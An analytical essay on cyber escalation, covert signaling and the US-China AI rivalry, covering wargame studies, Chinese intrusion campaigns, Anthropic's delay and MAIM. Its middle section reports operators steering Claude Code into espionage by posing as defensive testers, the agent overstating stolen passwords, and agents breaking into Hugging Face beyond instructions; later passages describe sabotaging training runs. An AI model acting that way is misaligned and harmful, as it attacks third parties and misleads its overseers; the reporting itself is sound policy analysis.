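In an experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans online and had each read about a hypothetical attack on important US infrastructure. The researchers varied the damage and whether the attack was a cyberattack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack. They reported in Good Authority that when a cyberattack killed thousands, 42 percent of respondents supported airstrikes in return. Support was 55 percent after a conventional attack with the same consequences and 62 percent after a nuclear one.

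The result suggests that people react to the means of an attack as well as to the harm it does. It is only partly reassuring, because 42 percent is still a lot of support for bombing another country. No cyberattack had killed on that scale, and Kreps and Schneider think respondents may have been unable to imagine how they would feel. The survey also covered ordinary Americans, but a few officials would make the decision, and it did not measure how Chinese citizens or leaders would react.

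Wargames put people in the role of those officials. Schneider studied games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, in which 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders responded to invented crises. She wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the players used cyber operations in remarkably consistent ways even though the adversaries and scenarios changed. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional ones. Many said they feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. Most researchers now think cyberattacks are fairly safe, and officials may become less cautious if they come to share that view.

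*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a later series of games that tested what happens when hackers can reach nuclear weapons. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear neighbor stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the second, it invaded. The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a cyber weapon likely to stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. They told others that their own launch system had the same weakness. The remaining teams had both or neither.

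| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | 0% |

The teams with a weakness became more careful because they were unsure that their weapons would work. The researchers had expected that fear of losing those weapons might push these teams to strike first. The teams with an exploit took more risks. Many combined it with air or special forces attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons, although they had been told in the instructions that nobody knew how long its effects would last. More than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway.

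To make sure they could still retaliate, some teams with a weakness let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or handed the decision to an automatic system, which was also dangerous.

The game has limits. Most players were not senior officials, no opponent responded to their moves, and the exploit was far better than any a real state is likely to have. Only about 9 percent of the second-scenario games, at most ten teams, ended in nuclear use, so the gap between 21 and 11 percent may be due to chance. The difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one is more reliable. *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2022), also based on a game with more than 500 players, found that cyber operations had little influence on how violent the crises became. Cyber operations seem to have little effect on a crisis unless they appear able to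 disarm the enemy, in which case the effect can be large.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) uses data from 394 games of Tantalus, with 1,090 players in total. Players chose an action, saw any threats from other players and could then change their minds, so the researchers could see when a threat had worked. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional attacks. But players seldom used threats to deter hacking, apparently because they thought hacking was inevitable. If governments behave the same way, some of the hacking that theorists attribute to constant contact may continue because nobody has tried hard to deter it.

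Almost none of this evidence comes from a confrontation between nuclear powers. Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, points out that no two nuclear-armed equals have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Although he helped develop the theory of tacit limits, he argues that those limits do not apply once such a crisis starts. A government short of time is likely to mistake an accident for an attack. He warns leaders not to count on hacking as a safe way to de-escalate.

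### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

Two Chinese campaigns show how much depends on what an intruder wants. US officials know them by names that Microsoft gave the hackers.

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that US law enforcement had sought under court orders. This was a serious loss, but intelligence services have always wanted such material, and the United States collects it too. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it accused of direct involvement, a response broadly consistent with the incident data.

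The other campaign, Volt Typhoon, targeted communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some on Guam, which hosts major US military bases. In February 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI reported that the hackers had stayed in some networks for at least five years. They often used stolen passwords and tools already on the computers, which made them hard to notice. The agencies concluded that the targets did not fit ordinary espionage and that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war with the United States.

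The agencies inferred the intruders' purpose largely from the targets they chose. Call records are valuable to a spy even if war never comes. A water company's control system contains few secrets, so years of hidden access to it make most sense for someone who may one day want to shut off the water. Location matters too, because an outage on Guam could slow American forces on their way to defend Taiwan.

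But the inference is uncertain because, as Borghard and Lonergan explain, a hacker must explore a network before disrupting it, and exploring looks the same as spying. The difference is what the hacker does next. Salt Typhoon's access could also have a wartime use, since someone inside a telephone network may be able to disrupt it. Booth and Reddie list four possible purposes for an intrusion: espionage, preparation, coercive signaling and imminent attack. Even if Volt Typhoon was not espionage, the other three call for very different responses. Armed forces prepare for wars they do not expect to fight, and a government may want its rival to find an intrusion and worry about it.

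China denies responsibility, and a Chinese government agency accused Washington of inventing the campaign. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the Americans present took this as an admission and a warning.

Volt Typhoon also exposes a gap in the theory of tacit limits. Fischerkeller and Harknett define the upper limit by effects, so the campaign stayed below it because the hackers shut nothing down. But its apparent purpose was to make it possible to exceed that limit. The nearest equivalent at sea is China's island-building, which hurt nobody but made later pressure easier.

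This kind of preparation is most dangerous during a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines a confrontation between the United States and China because any special risk from cyber operations should be easiest to see there. If American engineers found Chinese hackers in a power company's network during a standoff over Taiwan, US officials could not easily tell whether the hackers had been there for years or had just broken in to attack.

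### What AI changes

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign run largely by an AI agent. It concluded with high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

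The operators broke the work into small tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, mainly to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

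This was ordinary espionage by unusual means, and Washington did not treat it as a crisis. The attribution also came from a private company, and a government can ignore a company's finding more easily than one from its own agencies.

Other cases followed in early 2026. Google reported in February that APT31, a Chinese state hacking group, had used its Gemini model to analyze software weaknesses and plan tests against specific American targets. Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The criminal had limited skills, exploited weak passwords and moved on when a network was well defended. No state seems to have been involved, but the case shows that one person can now carry out as many intrusions as once suggested a large organization, which makes scale a weaker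 clue to state involvement.

AI also helps defenders, so its effect on the balance between attack and defense is uncertain. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asks how AI might affect each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose their target and moment, but they need time and risk provoking a response, while defenders design their own networks and can watch everything that happens on them. Lohn adds 48 other features of cyber conflict listed by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. He concludes that AI will strengthen some of these features, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so no single answer covers attack and defense as a whole.

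In theory, states have less reason to attack when technology favors the defender. But restraint can weaken even if the offense-defense balance stays the same. If AI let hackers find a new way in within hours and let defenders close it just as fast, neither side would gain an advantage, but a crisis would no longer have the long pauses that Borghard and Lonergan count on to give leaders time to think.

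### Will restraint last?

Several of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons look weaker now. An AI agent that can explore a network and write code for it shortens the search for a usable weapon and makes a lost one easier to replace, so attackers have less reason to save their tools. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) expect AI to make it worthwhile for states to try an enormous number of times to find a vulnerability, because each attempt costs so little. They also list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail.

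The limited damage from most cyberattacks is a more durable reason they stay below the threshold of war. An AI agent can break into a power company faster than a person can, but the resulting blackout is no deadlier. The public would probably also remain reluctant to answer hacking with bombs, at least until an attack killed many people.

The incident data are less reassuring about a future with many more operations. None of the 433 incidents recorded over 21 years was worse than level six, but that record is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to about one severe incident in 144. At that upper limit, the dataset's average of about 21 incidents a year would produce a severe one about every seven years. If AI increased the number of operations tenfold and the risk of each stayed the same, there would be more than one a year. The real risk is probably much lower, partly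 because the data leave out many harmless operations.

AI agents also make tacit limits harder to keep. Officials learn these limits by watching how a rival reacts, and an agent making several requests a second may do a great deal before anyone notices a reaction. In the campaign that Anthropic disrupted, people still approved the riskiest steps, so a government could have stopped at those points. Operators who want more speed will be tempted to remove those approvals. Agents can then go beyond their instructions, as they did in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

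Fischerkeller uses the term accidental escalation for an operation that has effects the people who ordered it did not intend. An intruder may not understand a complicated target, its code may spread to connected networks, or a local failure may set off a larger one. Less supervision makes each of these harder to catch. In principle, a state could program its AI agents never to touch hospitals or nuclear command systems, and software might follow the rule more consistently than hired hackers do, but the rival would have no way to check that the rule existed.

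Schneider's wargames suggest that the greatest danger is overconfidence, because players trusted a cyber weapon more than the instructions justified. An AI agent that exaggerates its success, as Claude did, could make this worse by falsely telling a commander that it controls an enemy system. Fear of AI-run attacks could also lead governments to automate their defenses, much as some teams automated their nuclear launch decisions. Two automatic systems could then react to each other before officials on either side understood what had started the exchange.

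AI developers are obvious targets, and an intrusion at one of them would be as hard to interpret as the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Copying a model's weights is espionage and would probably draw the usual response of sanctions and indictments. But the same access might let the hacker corrupt the next model during training. A company that found an intruder in its training systems could not be sure whether the intruder had only copied its work or had also tampered with it.

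## How rivals send signals when acts are ambiguous

At the Geneva meeting in December 2024, American officials took an indirect Chinese remark about Volt Typhoon as a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, Beijing was sending Washington a message through an operation it publicly denied. The same puzzle arises in gray-zone conflict generally, because states choose acts they can disown, yet often want the rival to understand who acted and why.

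### What makes a signal believable

Governments have reasons to bluff, so rivals discount what they say. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that a state can reveal its intentions through a costly signal, meaning an act that a state with other intentions would not take. It might use resources that it cannot recover, for example by moving an army to a border. Or its leader might make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, as Marcos did when he said that killing a Filipino would come close to an act of war.

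A large sacrifice does not by itself show that a state is cautious, because a less cautious state might make the same sacrifice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival would ease its pressure on any state it believed to be cautious, and that this relief is worth 5. If a cautious state would lose 3 by pausing its AI projects and a state bent on winning would lose 8, only the cautious state pauses, and the rival learns which kind of state it faces. If either state would lose 3, both would pause, and the rival would learn nothing.

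Gray-zone acts look like poor signals by this standard, because the state behind them usually risks little and can deny them. Bolton (2021) notes in *Mixed Messages*, a University of Chicago master's thesis, that theory would lead us to expect states as strong as Russia and China to show their resolve in the most public way available.

### Why a state might signal in secret

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that secret acts can carry credible messages because the relevant audiences can often see them. They studied Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War. In the 1980s, for instance, Moscow knew that Washington was arming the Afghan rebels, whatever either government said in public.

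The article that O'Rourke reviews in *Article Review 76* (2017) identifies three costs that make an ambiguous act believable as a signal. The state spends money and weapons that it cannot recover, it risks a stronger response from its rival, and its leader risks trouble at home if political opponents of the operation find out.

Secrecy can also help rivals limit a conflict. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Carson's book *Secret Wars* argues that enemies who know about each other's covert interventions sometimes say nothing because both fear escalation. A public that learns of an attack may demand a bigger response than its government wants. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington kept quiet about it. Because the act was clear to the rival government but ambiguous to the public, leaders on both sides could respond without newspapers and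 legislatures pushing them further.

O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive but doubts that a rival will always see resolve in a covert act. Covert action costs less than open intervention and carries less risk, so a rival might equally conclude that the state does not care enough to do more. She counts 66 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and six open ones. Washington avoided open force against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies for fear of a world war. But in most other cases, including Guatemala in 1954, it thought the stakes too low to justify an invasion.

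Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that whether a covert act shows resolve depends on what else the leader could have done. If the rival knows that open force was out of the question, it will compare the covert act with doing nothing, and the act will look resolute. That condition fits the United States and China fairly well, since neither could openly attack the other without risking nuclear war. O'Rourke also asks how the target would know that an act was a message, since states have many reasons for secrecy. That question is harder to answer for these two countries. Most Chinese and American hacking is worth doing for the stolen information alone, so a government that finds an intruder has little reason to assume that the intruder wanted to be found.

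### When nobody believes the denial

Carson's explanation requires the victim to keep quiet too. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) examine what happens when the victim is considering retaliation in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*. They separate deniability from uncertainty, because a state can deny an act that everyone knows it committed. Israel, for instance, said nothing for more than a decade about its 2007 strike on Syria's reactor, which probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

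Survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy compared deniable attacks, made through hackers or proxy groups, with attacks the aggressor could not deny. The cadets were more likely to favor escalating after a deniable attack, but they preferred milder responses.

Sukin and Hedgecock explain this with a ladder on which each rung is a more intense act. States hesitate near the top because another step could be ruinous, but near the bottom a step up carries little risk, and ignoring an attack might invite more. A state can escalate by one rung in response to a deniable attack and still be near the bottom.

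If that is right, a denial can limit the response even when nobody believes it. However, the study tested cadets, who may not decide as heads of government would, and it looks mainly at a single decision about how to respond. A long series of small escalations could still become dangerous.

### Reading ships around the Senkaku Islands

The Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited group in the East China Sea, are a good place to study signals because China has been sending ships there for years and Japan counts them. Japan controls the islands, while China and Taiwan claim them. Their territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles, and the contiguous zone, where foreign ships have more freedom, extends 12 miles beyond that. China can vary the number and type of ships it sends and how close they come.

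Bolton argues that China adjusts its message through its choice of tactics. Tactics near the upper limit of the gray zone show resolve, milder ones show restraint, and a mixture lets China change the status quo without provoking a war. She finds support for this in crises in 2010 and 2012. This is one student's study of one dispute, but the idea is plausible enough to compare with the wider record.

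In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the disputed Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, and Japan arrested its captain. Beijing responded mostly with diplomatic and economic pressure, and Japan released him within three weeks. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands from their private owner to keep them from Tokyo's nationalist governor, who planned to buy them and build there. Japanese officials saw the purchase as a way to avoid trouble, but Beijing treated it as a change in the status quo. Within days, six Chinese government ships entered the territorial sea around the islands, and China has patrolled the area regularly ever since.

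How close the ships come to shore seems to carry information. Japan's coast guard counted about 190 entries into the territorial sea by Chinese government ships in 2013 and fewer than 90 in 2014. In the contiguous zone, just outside the territorial sea, the count fell only from about 820 to about 730. Beijing may have wanted to calm the dispute without weakening its claim, and the two countries' leaders did meet in November 2014. But China was also merging several maritime agencies into a single coast guard at the time, which might have disrupted patrols.

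The type of ship also matters. In June 2016 a Chinese navy frigate entered the contiguous zone for the first time, and Japan's foreign ministry summoned the Chinese ambassador in the middle of the night. Chinese coast guard ships had been sailing through the same waters for years without causing such alarm.

The United States has responded mainly by making its commitment clearer. In 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the US-Japan defense treaty covers the Senkaku Islands. After China declared an air defense zone over the area in November 2013 and demanded that foreign aircraft report their flights, two American B-52 bombers flew through it without reporting. The following April, Barack Obama became the first US president to say publicly that the treaty applies to the islands. These responses suggest that American officials saw the Chinese patrols and the air zone partly as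 a test of the alliance.

Signals of this kind lose their meaning with use. By 2024 the contiguous-zone count had passed 1,300, and Chinese ships were there on 355 days of the year. Japan can no longer infer much about Beijing's mood from their presence, so China would have to do more to express anger. Withdrawing them could signal restraint, but it might look like giving up the claim. China also has many more coast guard ships than in 2012, so part of the increase may reflect the larger fleet.

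Bolton's theory also assumes that Beijing controls what each ship does. Japan said that a Chinese frigate aimed its weapons-targeting radar at a Japanese destroyer in January 2013. China denied it. If the frigate did so, Tokyo could not tell whether the order came from Beijing or from the captain.

### How Beijing might read four American acts

Research on signaling deals mostly with armed forces and intelligence services, so applying it to AI is an analogy. Four recent American acts show how it might work: the chip export controls, the September 2026 advisory on distillation, Anthropic's delay of its next model in November, and a December statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Chinese officials have publicly answered the first two. Any account of how they read the other two is an inference.

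| Act | Who pays | How someone with other aims could do the same | How Beijing might read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | American chip companies, in lost sales | A state that wanted to hold back China's whole economy would impose them too | Containment |
| Distillation advisory | US agencies, which reveal some of what they can detect | Officials could exaggerate, since outsiders cannot check most of the evidence | A warning, or a pretext for more restrictions |
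| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic, in time lost to competitors | A company could present an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause | Real caution, or a pause by a company that feels safely ahead |
| Cryptography statement | Both companies, in faster upgrades; US spies, if they could have used the flaws | Companies could overstate the flaws | A partial warning that leaves Washington with the details |

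Chip controls are expensive, but Washington would impose them whether it only feared China's army or wanted to keep China behind in everything, so the expense does not show which motive it has. Letting civilian buyers have good chips would be a clearer signal, because only a government with the narrower aim would be comfortable doing so. The January 2026 decision to consider licenses for the H200 could have been such a signal, but it also earned money for Nvidia, and some American analysts described it as a way to keep China dependent. Trump made the harsher reading more plausible in September when he dismissed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'*, 2026).

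In the distillation advisory, Washington made a public accusation about an issue that US officials had already raised privately in Chengdu in July. By Carson's logic, going public left Washington with less freedom, because American politicians could now demand a response. The advisory came about two weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet.

Sukin and Hedgecock note that victims of hacking often cannot publish their proof without exposing their weaknesses or detection methods. Much the same is true of distillation, so the public may not be able to tell a true accusation from an exaggerated one. But Beijing can ask DeepSeek or Alibaba what they did. If the charges are true, Beijing learns how much Washington can detect, even while denying them. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits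 back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Anthropic's delay looks most like a signal of restraint. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it also had new shareholders to consider.

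Anthropic appears to give up little by waiting 14 days. The AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's group of forecasters, estimated that the wait would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up while AI was speeding up its own development. In that case, Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

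Outsiders also have trouble checking that the pause is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some reassurance to Americans, but Chinese officials may trust it less.

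In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supports keeping the export controls. A Chinese reader could conclude that Anthropic is slowing down only as far as its lead allows. The better security is also ambiguous, because it would keep a dangerous model away from both criminals and Chinese spies.

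The cryptography statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published jointly on December 5 mixes disclosure and secrecy (Anthropic, 2026). Each company said that, while testing unreleased models, it had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They had reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

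A government that only wanted to exploit the flaws would have preferred silence, because the warning prompts everyone, including China, to switch to newer encryption that the flaws do not affect. So the disclosure has some value as a signal of restraint. The companies also backed up the claim by moving their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expense they would be unlikely to take on if they were bluffing.

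Chinese officials still do not know how long the companies or the US government have had the methods, or whether American spies have used them. One of China's own encryption standards relies on the mathematics of elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether the flaws affect that kind of mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws...* (2026). Washington's wording was inconsistent. On December 2, a joint statement by three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the later statements as a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings. A rival looking for a deliberate message in all this might mistake confusion for one.

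Washington has similar trouble reading China. Chinese companies release powerful models for anyone to use, which could show that China is not seeking sole control of the technology. It could also be a way for companies that are behind to win customers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wants the best AI to be open and cheap because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He seems sincere, but a company with purely commercial motives would release the same models.

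### Does a company speak for its state?

AI companies send signals too, but unlike a coast guard ship, they do not clearly act for a government. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Within two days, Trump had dismissed the idea, the state-backed newspaper Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China's foreign ministry, asked about it, had warned against "fearmongering". Observers in Beijing would have been wrong to read the essay as American policy. They would also have been wrong to dismiss Anthropic and OpenAI's December statement as a mere company announcement, because the companies had settled its timing and content with the government.

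Sukin and Hedgecock describe a similar problem with proxy groups. Outsiders may know that a state sponsors a group without knowing how far it directs a particular attack, and the state can exploit that doubt. Chinese officials face much the same question about how far the US government was involved in Anthropic's actions, although Washington does not control the company as a sponsor controls a militia.

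Some Chinese commentators have begun to treat AI companies as part of the state. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes Liu Shaoshan, who leads robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen. Liu argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article that People's Daily Online republished, critics instead said Amodei was worried about competition.

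Companies can also have aims that conflict with the signals they send. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety and also to tighten limits on its access to chips. He sees no contradiction because he thinks a safe American lead makes slowing down possible. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what such cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

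Even sincere restraint by one company does not restrain its country. If Anthropic pauses and its American competitors carry on, China faces nearly the same competition from the United States as before. Likewise, if DeepSeek announced a pause tomorrow, US officials would want to know whether Alibaba had stopped too, and whether the Communist Party had approved or ordered the announcement.

### What would make restraint believable

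A pause would persuade the other government only if a country determined to win would lose much more by pausing than a cautious one would. A six-week pause at one company is too little to do that. Lifland and his colleagues propose that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under their plan, if talks failed and China kept racing, the United States would resume research slowly and try to hold China back. A national pause would be a strong signal because the American lead is short, but Amodei considers it too dangerous for the same reason.

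Chip controls complicate this trade-off. The more tightly Washington holds China back, the less the United States loses by pausing, and the less Beijing can learn from the pause. Loosening the controls during a pause would make it more convincing but also riskier. There may be no way to make restraint both safe for the country that shows it and persuasive to its rival.

The rival must also be able to check whether a signal is true. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some bank regulators already have, and called this the key step for verifying promises to slow down. His example of an evaluator was METR, an American nonprofit. Beijing would have more confidence in a team that included its own experts or people from a country it trusted, but American companies and security officials would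 worry about what those experts took home. Satellites are less intrusive and could show that a whole data center had shut down, but not that a company had stopped training one model while using the same chips for something else.

Governments would also have to back the pause. A law or public order covering every leading developer would show Beijing that Washington had chosen to pause, and reversing it would be embarrassing. Even so, Chinese officials might doubt that the pause would last, because Washington has often changed its chip rules.

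Cryptography may offer an easier place to start. Washington could tell Beijing privately which algorithms are weak, perhaps over the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September. A state planning to use the flaws against China would not do that, so the message would be a costly signal in Fearon's sense. Keeping it private would also spare both governments a public argument. But China could use the information against anyone who had not yet upgraded. Waiting until most important systems have switched would reduce that danger but also weaken the signal. Anthropic and OpenAI could then publish their methods and the dates of their discoveries, so that Chinese cryptographers could judge how promptly Washington had warned Beijing.

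## How the AI rivalry could escalate

The AI rivalry could escalate even if neither government wants a war. One might sabotage the other's AI projects and meet a stronger response than it expected. Leaders who feared that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead might attack while they still could. An AI agent might also break into a foreign network on its own, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Sabotage and preventive attack overlap, because sabotage of an AI project is also usually meant to keep a rival from growing stronger. But a state can repeat small, deniable acts of sabotage for years, much as China applies pressure at sea, whereas leaders launch a preventive attack because they think time is running out.

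Most of the evidence on how the rivalry could escalate comes from arguments, game models and exercises. There is real-world evidence for the risk of accidents, because AI agents have already broken into another company's systems without being told to.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known argument about sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They argue that a state that had it alone might build weapons that left other countries defenseless, or might lose control of the AI, and that either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival. They conclude that rivals would sabotage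 such a project before it succeeded, and that no state would try for sole control if it expected sabotage.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

1. Spies and hackers find out how far the project has progressed.
2. Insiders tamper with the training data or the weights, or hackers quietly spoil the training so that the finished model performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet.
3. Hackers openly disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
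4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centers. The three authors think this will probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the threat is credible because AI projects are easy to damage and a rival has much to lose by waiting, and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a sabotaged training run for the start of a war. They also want governments to put data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to develop cyber tools good enough to make missiles unnecessary.

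Espionage and covert sabotage fall within the gray zone, unlike a missile strike. MAIM therefore assumes that states can avoid more severe actions by using or threatening gray-zone acts. MAIM is close to hassling, so it could embolden a rival in the way Schram describes.

Covert sabotage also has a weakness as a deterrent. If hackers spoil a training run so subtly that the engineers blame their own code, the company loses time but its government learns nothing about what the rival will tolerate. Once engineers know such sabotage is possible, they may also suspect it when a run fails for ordinary reasons.

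### Objections to MAIM

The most detailed criticism is a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr, who wrote the standard account of the gray zone, restated the objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

The first is that the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious point at which an attack becomes necessary. And the threat may encourage racing, since a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack.

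They worry most that MAIM would make both countries more nervous, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if rivals can see each other's progress, and that this is harder than the proposal assumes. A government that judged a rival's progress by counting data centers might attack one that only served customers and miss a smaller project that had found a better method.

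Hendrycks later answered critics in an article with Adam Khoja that put less weight on the comparison with nuclear weapons. The original proposal also contains part of an answer to doubts about credibility. A saboteur who wants to delay the most advanced model needs to reach only the few places where its developer is training it, and can use code instead of missiles, whereas the critics at RAND are thinking of an attack large enough to stop a country's AI industry.

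The disagreement is therefore partly about what sabotage has to achieve. A government would readily use milder attacks, but those would probably delay a determined rival by only weeks or months. Stuxnet damaged about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Attacks strong enough to stop a national program might start a war. For MAIM to work, some attack must do lasting damage without provoking a military response, and nobody has shown that such an attack exists.

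The objection about the missing trigger seems weaker, because the US-Philippine defense treaty also has a vague trigger and still appears to have deterred the worst Chinese acts. But everyone can see a ship ramming another ship. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center because of what it believed was happening inside, other governments would have to rely on the US account.

### Mazarr's alternative

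Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Scientific discoveries need testing and new products need factories, so even a large advance would take years to become a practical advantage. On that view, no single moment will give one country complete dominance or force its rivals to attack or lose. He expects smaller dangers to accumulate instead, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with AI or a model causing harm by itself.

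The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography are a fair test of this view. The advance fits Mazarr's picture in that it came in one field and gave nobody general dominance, but it came suddenly. A government that had kept the discovery secret might have read its rival's messages for some time, which is a larger advantage than the word "gradual" suggests.

Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

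- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. They would also work together on dangers that both fear, such as biological terrorism.
- Washington would spend more on learning what rival AI programs can do and on tracing attacks to their source.
- It would keep investing in AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to panic.
- Above all, it would make the country harder to hurt, by dispersing and protecting data centers, strengthening infrastructure and preparing the public for disruption.

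Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Peace between the superpowers rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, which made attacking pointless, whereas MAIM relies on each side being able to attack first. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore want data centers to remain vulnerable enough for the threat to work, while Mazarr wants to hide some and harden the rest.

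Mazarr's plan could cause some of the fear it is meant to prevent. Hidden data centers are safer from attack, but they give a rival more reason to suspect a secret project. Heavy investment meant to prevent panic in Washington could cause it in Beijing. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He also admits that leaders who believed a sudden and decisive advantage was near might behave as MAIM predicts, even if they were wrong. For now he sees little sign of such fear. American officials assume they are ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

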